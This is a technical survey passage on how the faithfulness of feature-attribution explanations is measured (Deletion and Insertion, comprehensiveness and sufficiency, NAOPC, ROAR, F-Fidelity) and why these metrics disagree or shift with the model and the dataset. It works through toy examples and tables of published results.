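| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
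| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The order was also the same for a second network, VGG16. But whether the two metrics agree about a pair of methods can depend on the dataset. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) compared RISE with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. On ImageNet, RISE was far ahead on Insertion (0.50 against 0.28) but behind on Deletion (0.044 against 0.014). On CIFAR, a set of much smaller photographs, RISE was ahead on both, though only very slightly on Deletion.

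The sharpness of the maps may explain the reversal. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports scores for one attribution method at several grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images. Finer grids, which give sharper maps, improved Deletion scores, while coarser grids improved Insertion scores. With a sharp map, Deletion quickly removes the details the prediction needs. Insertion rebuilds the prediction from an empty image, which takes more context, and a spread-out map restores that context earlier.

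*Making Sense of Dependence* recommends Deletion over Insertion on the grounds that Deletion tests images close to the original. This is true only of the first steps, since Deletion continues until nothing is left of the image. The paper also proposes an attribution method that does best on Deletion, so its recommendation is not neutral.

### Comparing attributions with changes in the output

Deletion and Insertion use only the ranking of the features. A map that gives the top pixel a score of 500 does no better or worse than one that gives it 5, as long as the order is the same. μFidelity, also called faithfulness correlation, takes the sizes of the attributions into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed it in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). A program removes a random set of $n$ features, records how far the output falls, and adds up the attributions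 of the removed features. After many such sets, it computes the correlation between the two quantities:

$$\mu\text{Fidelity} = \operatorname{Corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)$$

The score lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. With $n = 1$, the test removes one feature at a time and is the metric Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) called "faithfulness".

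A correlation checks only whether larger attributions go with larger falls in output. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, requires the amounts to match as well. A random perturbation $I$ specifies how much to subtract from each feature. The attributions predict a fall in output of $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each attribution times the amount subtracted, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

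$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Infidelity treats each attribution as a rate of change. In the earlier example of $f(a,b) = 3a + b$ at $(1, 2)$, the gradient gave 3 and 1, and Integrated Gradients gave 3 and 2. Setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 2, so infidelity multiplies the attribution for $b$ by 2 to predict the fall in the output. The output falls by 2, which matches the prediction from the gradient, but the prediction from Integrated Gradients is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The gradient therefore gets a perfect score, and Integrated Gradients gets a worse one because its attributions are total contributions rather than rates of change.

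### Testing a chosen set of features

Explanations of text classifiers often consist of a few selected words, called a rationale, with no scores attached. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) proposed two metrics for them. Comprehensiveness deletes the rationale $R$ and records how much the output falls:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

A higher value is better, because deleting the words behind a prediction should weaken it. Sufficiency deletes everything else:

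$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{+R})$$

Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better, because the prediction should weaken little when the model sees only a rationale that is enough to support it. To score an attribution method on either metric, researchers use the $k$ features with the highest attributions as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

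Agarwal and colleagues (2022) built a similar pair of metrics for other kinds of data. They add random noise to features instead of deleting them, and record the size of the change in output in either direction:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|, \qquad \text{PGU} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x'')\big|$$

In $x'$ the noise affects the $k$ most important features, and in $x''$ it affects all the others. A faithful attribution should have a high prediction gap on important features (PGI) and a low prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). Both use absolute changes, so noise that raises the output counts as much as noise that lowers it, whereas in comprehensiveness a rise counts against the rationale.

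### How two metrics can reverse a ranking

Take a classifier that gives a film review a score for being negative. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if the review contains the words "dreadful", "boring" and "refund", and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

$$f = 0.6\,(a \text{ OR } b) + 0.4\,c$$

A review with all three words scores 1. One explanation picks "dreadful" as the reason for the score, and another picks "refund".

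| Word picked | Output without the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with the word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful ($a$) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| refund ($c$) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Removing "dreadful" changes nothing because "boring" still triggers the OR. But "dreadful" alone keeps 0.6 of the score, more than "refund" does. So "refund" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, and "dreadful" is better by sufficiency. The two metrics disagree even without error or noise because comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction depends on the word, while sufficiency measures how much of the prediction the word can support by itself.

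The conflict remains when explanations can be longer. Among pairs of words, "dreadful" and "boring" have the best comprehensiveness (0.6), while "refund" with either of those words has the best sufficiency (0).

Deletion and Insertion can disagree in the same way. If the reference input is a review with none of the three words, and straight lines join the points of each curve, the ranking "refund, dreadful, boring" scores 0.57 on Deletion and 0.63 on Insertion. The ranking "dreadful, refund, boring" scores 0.70 on both. The first ranking is better on Deletion, and the second is better on Insertion.

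The settings of a single metric can matter just as much. For this review, Occlusion gives the words attributions of 0, 0 and 0.4, and SHAP gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the infidelity test removes one word at a time, Occlusion scores a perfect 0 and SHAP scores 0.06. If it removes two at a time, SHAP still scores 0.06 but Occlusion scores 0.12, so the order reverses. μFidelity changes even more, from 1 for both methods with one word removed to −1 for both with two. The most damaging pair to remove is "dreadful" and "boring", and both methods give that pair the smallest total. (A μFidelity of −1 is easy to reach with only three possible pairs, and an input with thousands of features would rarely produce such a swing.)

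The OR causes all these conflicts. If the model added up a separate contribution from each word, removing a word would lower the output by exactly as much as the word adds on its own, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency would rank single words identically. Disagreement between the two metrics can therefore be a sign that features interact in the model.

### An underspecified requirement

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict extends to more than two metrics. They construct a model with four features whose output for the input is 20 and never falls when a feature is added. Each of three attributions then comes first on a different metric, with the two highest-scoring features as the rationale:

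| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A developer who wants to present any of the three as the most faithful can do so by choosing the metric.

Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by breaking each metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Infidelity perturbs the input at random, favours explanations with a small error in the predicted change, and averages the results. μFidelity also checks attributions against changes in output but combines the results through a correlation. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both reward a fall in output and differ only in the inputs they compare.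 Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether this disagreement arises because researchers hold rival ideas of what faithfulness means, because they agree on what to measure but use instruments with different errors, or because they share a general idea that leaves some choices open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the last of these. All eight metrics score an explanation using the model's outputs, so in their view the basic idea is shared. And since each rewritten metric reproduces the original ranking exactly, the metrics define different quantities rather than measuring one quantity with different errors.

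Whatever the eight metrics show, an attribution can't be judged accurate until someone specifies what its score means. A high score for "dreadful" could mean that the prediction depends on the word, that the word is enough to support the prediction, or only that the word ranks above others, and the score could be accurate in one of these senses but not another.

This second argument is stronger, because the first depends partly on how Shanklin and colleagues chose their cases. They include a metric only if it evaluates explanations using the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. This rule would exclude a metric based on the rival idea that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal steps. They also leave out tests that retrain the model after removing features.

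If they are right, no experiment can find the one correct metric, but the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice. Their example is the notice an American lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection also maximizes a variant of μFidelity.

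The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused credit instead of granting it, and to help applicants see where they fell short. Both purposes fairly clearly favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its example uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

How to treat interacting factors remains an open question. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.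 If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem in general, because changing one factor has no effect when either of two is enough to trigger a penalty, as in the film review.

### Are the metrics reliable?

Other researchers take the same disagreements as evidence that some metrics are unreliable. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 comparison by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, according to which some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". On this view, part of the conflict is measurement error, which choosing a purpose carefully won't remove.

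The best-known evidence comes from Tomsett and colleagues, who borrowed their checks from psychological testing. Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly, but they can check whether their tests give consistent results. A test needs this consistency, called reliability, to measure anything well, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing.

Tomsett and colleagues trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small colour photographs, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared Saliency, Gradient × Input, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance backwards through the network) and a version of SHAP. As a control, they added an edge detector, which produces similar-looking maps without using the network. They scored the maps with AOPC, in both removal orders, and with the one-pixel-at-a-time correlation. They tried both the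 dataset's average colour and random colours as replacements for the removed pixels.

Their first check treats each image as a judge who ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures how well the judges agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image yields the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistently low rank had increased the agreement. For the one-pixel correlation, $\alpha$ was between 0.04 and 0.18.

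The low agreement could arise even if the metrics are sound. Human judges assess the same patient, whereas each image here has its own set of maps, and Gradient × Input may be more faithful on some images than on others. Even so, a method's average score would be a poor guide to how faithful any particular map is, and a user often has only one map.

Another check compared the metrics with one another. Across images, the rank correlation between the one-pixel correlation and AOPC with the most relevant pixels removed first was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of this AOPC test, one replacing pixels with average colours and the other with random colours, had a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.77.

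The overall rankings differed too. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, Gradient × Input ranked highest with average replacement colours, and SHAP ranked highest with random ones. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the ranking roughly reversed. Gradient × Input came last, and deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector did best, even though the edge detector uses no information about the network and the methods it beat were designed to explain it.

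Tomsett and colleagues trace the edge detector's success to how the test removes pixels. An edge map gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour destroys little information that the network needs. For methods that produce negative attributions, the test removed the most negative pixels first. On images that the network classified with near certainty, this hurt the prediction more than removing random pixels did, but on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the same methods did better than random.

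These results contain both kinds of disagreement. The reversal between the two removal orders appeared with both average and random replacement colours, so random error cannot explain it. Shanklin and colleagues could say that the two orders test different claims, though the edge detector's success suggests that one of the tests is also flawed. The winner also changed with the replacement colour, which looks more like measurement error, since nobody who reads a map is making a claim about replacement colours. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of reference may be part of the claim in some settings and part of the measurement in others.

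One network and one dataset cannot support a general verdict, and Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration that metrics *can* be unreliable. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated two of the checks on more datasets, but with metrics of another kind. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class and two from other classes, and asked each attribution method to explain the target class. Positive attributions should then fall on the two target photographs. Precision is the share that does:

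$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{positive attribution on target photographs}}{\text{all positive attribution}}$$

The agreement between images about the ranking of eight attribution methods varied widely:

| Photographs in the square | $\alpha$, ResNet-50 | $\alpha$, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

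Fresz and colleagues conclude that their metrics are reliable in most cases, but the precision results support this only for ResNet-50 on cats and cars and on ImageNet as a whole. Agreement was poor for both networks on the two dog breeds. The test assumes that the evidence for a class lies in the photographs of that class, which Fresz and colleagues expect to be false when classes share most of their features. The score is therefore least dependable on pairs of similar classes, like the foxes on which attribution maps failed to help people.

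Some of Fresz and colleagues' other metrics, which also use negative attributions, reached much higher agreement on the dogs. One was sensitivity, the share of attribution on the target photographs that is positive, with an $\alpha$ of 0.98 for ResNet-50. But a method that rarely returns negative values scores well on sensitivity regardless of where it places attribution, so the high agreement may reflect each method's balance of positive and negative values more than its faithfulness. They acknowledge that precision is also flawed, because a map that puts all its attribution on a single pixel of a target photograph gets a perfect score.

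## Why faithfulness scores shift with the model and the dataset

Researchers often compare faithfulness scores between models, for instance to show that a new training method makes a network easier to explain. The comparison assumes that equally accurate attributions get equal scores. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compare models this way, and used a few small formulas to show that the assumption is false.

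### Correct attributions with different scores

Take two linear models with four features, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

If all four features are 1, both models output 1, and the correct attribution of each feature is its weight. Edin and colleagues set the features to zero one at a time and compute AOPC, which here is the average fall in output over the four steps. They call it comprehensiveness when they zero the highest-ranked features first (higher is better) and sufficiency when they zero the lowest-ranked first (lower is better).

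| Model and order of removal | Fall after 1 | after 2 | after 3 | after 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, highest first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$, highest first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| $f_1$, lowest first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $f_2$, lowest first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model scores better on both metrics, although neither set of attributions could be improved. Most of its output comes from one feature, so the output drops sharply when that feature is removed. Relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that it should be measured separately, not as part of faithfulness.

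Interactions between features have a similar effect. Edin and colleagues compare a model built from ORs with one built from ANDs:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ OR } x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ AND } x_4)$$

These models have no weights that could serve as correct attributions, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal and recorded the highest and lowest average comprehensiveness. The average lies between 0.325 and 0.6 for the OR model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the AND model, so even the worst ranking for the AND model scores higher than the best ranking for the OR model. This is because, as in the earlier film review, removing one feature of an OR pair changes nothing, whereas removing one feature of an AND pair removes the pair's whole contribution.

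Faithfulness scores also depend on the length of the input. Suppose a classifier's output depends on a single word of a review, and the attribution correctly ranks that word first. Comprehensiveness is then 1 whatever the review's length. But sufficiency, for which lower is better, is $1/N$ for a review of $N$ words, because the output falls only at the last step. It is 0.2 for a review of 5 words and below 0.01 for one of 132 words, a more than 20-fold improvement with the same classifier and an equally correct attribution. These are the median lengths of the shortest and longest sets of reviews in the experiments of Edin and colleagues.

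### Scoring against the best and worst rankings

Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach for the same model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{high}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{low}}}$$

NAOPC stands for normalized AOPC. The formula here subtracts the lower limit in the numerator, as the paper's algorithm does. The paper's equation subtracts the upper limit instead, which would put every score between −1 and 0. With this normalization, both linear models get the best possible scores, 1 on comprehensiveness and 0 on sufficiency.

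The OR model still has no ranking that is perfect on both metrics. The ranking that does best on comprehensiveness gets 0.27 on normalized sufficiency. Normalization puts scores on a common scale, but it doesn't determine which metric to use.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exhaustive search tries every order in which the features can be removed, and 12 words have 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order step by step. It tries removing each feature, keeps the $B$ partial orders with the largest total fall so far, extends each by every remaining feature, and repeats until no features remain. A second run keeps the smallest totals to find the lower limit. For $N$ features, each limit takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With $B = 5$, the search took around a minute for an input of 100 features on a data-centre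 processor and around ten minutes for one of 512.

A narrow beam can miss the true limit when features interact. In the OR model, removing any single feature first has no effect, so a search with a beam of 1 may start with $x_3$. It then removes $x_4$, the only feature whose removal now has an effect, and finds an upper limit of 0.4 when the true limit is 0.6. An attribution that ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ first would exceed the limit the search found. A beam of 5 gave stable limits on most of the datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that interactions of this kind are the reason, but they did not check.

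One study tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models with four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Each model was trained on one of five datasets: three for sentiment, AG-News, and SNLI, which labels whether one sentence follows from another. On short reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, the highest possible faithfulness score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa but poor for the BERT.

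The next table shows how far the rankings before and after normalization agreed, as Kendall correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
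| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization mostly changed the ranking of the models and left the ranking of the attribution methods unchanged. Sufficiency on SNLI shows the opposite pattern, so Edin and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as consistent across all datasets. The large changes in model rankings were in sufficiency on the three sentiment datasets and in comprehensiveness on AG-News. The models' comprehensiveness rankings on the sentiment datasets changed only slightly.

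Large differences between models remain after normalization. Edin and colleagues tested a BERT and a RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB, on longer Yelp reviews. DecompX, an attribution method designed for transformers, was the best of the eight methods in this test. Its normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for the BERT and 0.44 for the RoBERTa. The other methods also did much worse on the RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa breaks assumptions that attribution methods rely on, such as the independence of features, but they did not examine the model's internal workings.

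Another possibility is that the RoBERTa model reacts erratically to text with words missing. Normalization cannot rule this out, because the search for the limits uses the same altered texts as the score. If masking a few words makes the model's predictions erratic, a removal order that exploits this will raise the upper limit, and an attribution that correctly describes how the model processes ordinary reviews will look worse by comparison.

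### Lost evidence or a strange input?

Removing features can lower a classifier's output because the evidence is gone or because the altered input is unlike the training data, and the metrics in the previous section don't distinguish these causes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the evidence, but the original network could not use it in that form.

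Removing words to test faithfulness can also give a model unfamiliar input, and how unfamiliar depends on the model. BERT was trained on text containing mask tokens, so a masked word is a familiar symbol to it. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) points out that language models trained to predict the next word never saw a mask token in pretraining, while deleting a word keeps the text more natural but shifts the position of every later word. A gap between the scores of two architectures may come from such differences in how the test removes words.

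### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address the off-distribution problem with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). They rank the pixels of every training and test image by attribution and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images. The test images now match the network's training distribution, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held information. A better attribution method causes a larger fall. They trained five networks for each method and level of removal, and included a random ranking and an edge detector as controls.

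On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient) all did worse than a random ranking at every level. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random. Two relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Both worked best with plain gradients on ImageNet and the food photographs, but with Guided Backprop on the birds.

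This result is partly due to the signs of the gradients, though people often cite it as proof that gradients are no better than guessing. The experiment ranks pixels by signed gradient, so a pixel that strongly lowers the output lands at the bottom. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which moves such pixels to the top, all three basic methods did slightly better than random.

ROAR also tests whether an attribution is true of the data, rather than whether it is faithful to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions, but they argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that scores from a series of new networks mainly indicate how well an attribution method finds the dataset's key features.

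The demonstration that Hooker and colleagues offer in favour of ROAR illustrates this objection. They generated data with 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to data with 16 features, all of them noisy and only four informative about the label. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

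But the fitted model uses the 12 uninformative features. The noise $\eta$ is about ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares fit gives weight to all 16 features so that the noise cancels. The 12 features are suppressor variables, so removing them without retraining hurts the model. A new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so retraining hides the original model's dependence on the other 12. The ranking that scores poorly under ROAR describes the data badly, but it describes the original model better than the retrained accuracy suggests.

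Redundant features cause the opposite mistake, making a faithful attribution look unfaithful. If two features carry the same information and the attribution method correctly identifies the one the model uses, removing it doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the model learns to use the other. Accuracy falls only when both are removed. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop at that point. Recursive ROAR, a successor from 2022, removes features in small steps and recomputes the attributions on the retrained model after each step, so they can identify the second feature once the first is removed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, say that this separates unfaithful attributions from redundancy, but that removal with retraining can also create new redundancy and make attributions look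 less faithful than they are.

When a network is retrained on images with the attributed pixels removed, the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If an attribution method picks out exactly the pixels of a bicycle, removing them leaves a bicycle-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the method scores badly even though it found the right pixels. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, cite this information leak as their main reason to avoid retraining on images altered according to the attributions.

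Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to raise or lower the score without changing how much a map reveals about the model. They processed finished attribution maps with operations that use neither the model nor the data, and the ROAR scores often improved even though such operations cannot add information about the model. Across three image datasets, blurrier maps tended to score better, and the pattern also appeared in ROAD, a variant that replaces removed pixels less conspicuously. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels from those around them but can't reconstruct a whole missing region. The same effect might explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while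 the others removed pixels spread over the image.

### Making removal familiar to the model

Newer tests try to keep altered inputs familiar without training a new model for each attribution method. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a single copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of all features. Because the missing parts are random, they cannot leak what an attribution method has found. The test then removes a random selection of the features that an explanation ranks highest, and it never removes more than the copy has learned to tolerate. If the input has $d$ features, the explanation contains $s$ of them, and the tester wanted to remove a share $\alpha$ of the explanation, the share becomes

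$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

For an image of 10,000 pixels with $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 1,000 pixels. If the explanation contains 4,000 pixels and $\alpha = 0.5$, the test removes 1,000 of them instead of 2,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by degrading attribution methods with increasing amounts of random noise, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The ordinary removal test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above correct ones. But F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may rely on different features from the original.

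Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid the copy by preparing the model itself. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets with half of each training batch intact and half masked, drawing the share of masked words at random between 0% and 100%. The accuracy on complete texts did not suffer. They then compared the model's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation inputs, using a statistical test for off-distribution inputs. Only the models with masked training passed consistently. (Passing means that the test found no sign of strangeness, which is weaker than proof that the inputs are familiar.)

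Their metric masks the highest-ranked words in steps, recomputes the attributions each time, and measures how much lower the accuracy is than when random words are masked. A score of 0 means the accuracy is the same as with random masking, and 100 means the first step already lowers accuracy to its level on fully masked text. Methods that distinguish positive from negative attributions can exceed 100 because they can push the model towards a wrong label. The table gives some results for SST2 and bAbI-2, a set of artificial reasoning questions.

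| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size only) | 40 | 96 |
| Gradient × Input, signed | −12 | 66 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 45 | 98 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 106 | 136 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 171 | 136 |
| Beam search for the best order | 187 | 139 |

The dataset still matters after both models have been trained on masked inputs. Signed Gradient × Input is worse than random on the film reviews (SST2) but well above random on the reasoning questions (bAbI-2). Relative to the best order that beam search found, the gradient reaches 22% on SST2 and 69% on bAbI-2. Part of that difference comes from signs, which matter more on SST2, as the two Integrated Gradients rows show. The high scores of the last two methods are less informative than they look, because both methods mask words and observe the result, as the metric does, and beam search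 directly optimizes the metric.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) have since applied the same idea to pretraining in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They present Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that is trained to restore text with anywhere from none to all of its words masked. They split faithfulness into two conditions. Validity requires that training covered the altered inputs used in the test, and agreement requires that the attributions predict the effect of an alteration within a stated tolerance. Masked training ensures validity but not agreement. In the film-review example, masking one word at a time gives "dreadful" and "boring" attributions of zero, which fail to predict the effect of masking both, even if the model was trained on masked text.

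Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, according to the company's own measurements. But masked training cannot help explain a model that already exists. A model trained on masked text may also rely on more words than it otherwise would, since any of them could be missing.

For images, one alternative is to fill the removed region with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with inpainting and discards results that change the image to an unrelated class. The score then depends on the inpainting method as well as the classifier. Transformers allow a more direct solution because they divide an image into patches and can leave some out of the computation.

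Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested this on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared several ways of removing patches in a Deletion test, where lower scores are better:

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Left out of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
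| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method was barely better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, was slightly worse. When the transformer left the patches out, all the methods clearly beat the random ranking. Black was outside the scans' brightness range, so a black patch probably disturbed the network wherever it fell.

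Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches, but their results for class-specific explanations show less change than this suggests. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places under every kind of removal, including a fourth that used the darkest value in each scan, and HiResCAM always came last among the attribution methods. The distance from random did change, and a developer would use that distance to decide whether a method works at all. The evidence comes from one network, which classified only 57% of the 116 test samples correctly.

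### More features, worse values

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, examined whether metric values vary with dataset size. They used 32 tabular datasets with 4 to 1,776 features and tested logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They explained predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works from samples) and Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average.

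Pereira and colleagues used five metrics, arranged so that a lower value is better. Two measure faithfulness, two measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and one measures complexity, meaning how evenly the attribution spreads over the features. All five worsened as the number of features rose. The correlation was 0.71 for complexity and weak to moderate for faithfulness.

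The complexity result follows partly from how the metric is defined. Complexity is the entropy of the attribution shares, and its maximum is the natural logarithm of the number of features. An explanation that gives every feature the same score gets 1.39 on the smallest dataset and 7.48 on the largest, although it is equally uninformative on both. Dividing the entropy by its maximum would remove this effect.

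The faithfulness metrics have no such built-in ceiling, so their rise is harder to interpret. The attributions may really be worse on the larger datasets. LIME and Kernel SHAP each fitted their linear model to 200 altered copies of the input, regardless of the dataset's size. That is plenty for 4 features, but with more than 200 features the linear model has more coefficients than data points. Feature Ablation doesn't have this problem, but its scores on one of the faithfulness metrics were often nearly perfect because that metric, like Feature Ablation, removes features and records the change in the output.

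How a table encodes its categories also matters. Pereira and colleagues turned each category into a separate feature, so a column with 50 countries becomes 50 features, exactly one of which is 1. Replacing one of these features with its average produces a row that doesn't correspond to any single country. Tables with many categories therefore have more features and produce less realistic inputs in the removal test. The correlations can't separate these causes, and with only 32 datasets, the one with 1,776 features may strongly influence them.

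A method that gets a worse faithfulness score on a table with 300 features than on one with 10 may still describe the model just as accurately. Comparing how methods rank within each dataset is safer than comparing their scores, as the stable rankings in Edin and colleagues' experiments suggest. Comparing scores across datasets requires at least knowing the score of a random feature ranking and the best attainable score on each dataset, and using more samples for datasets with more features.

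## Tests in which the important features are known

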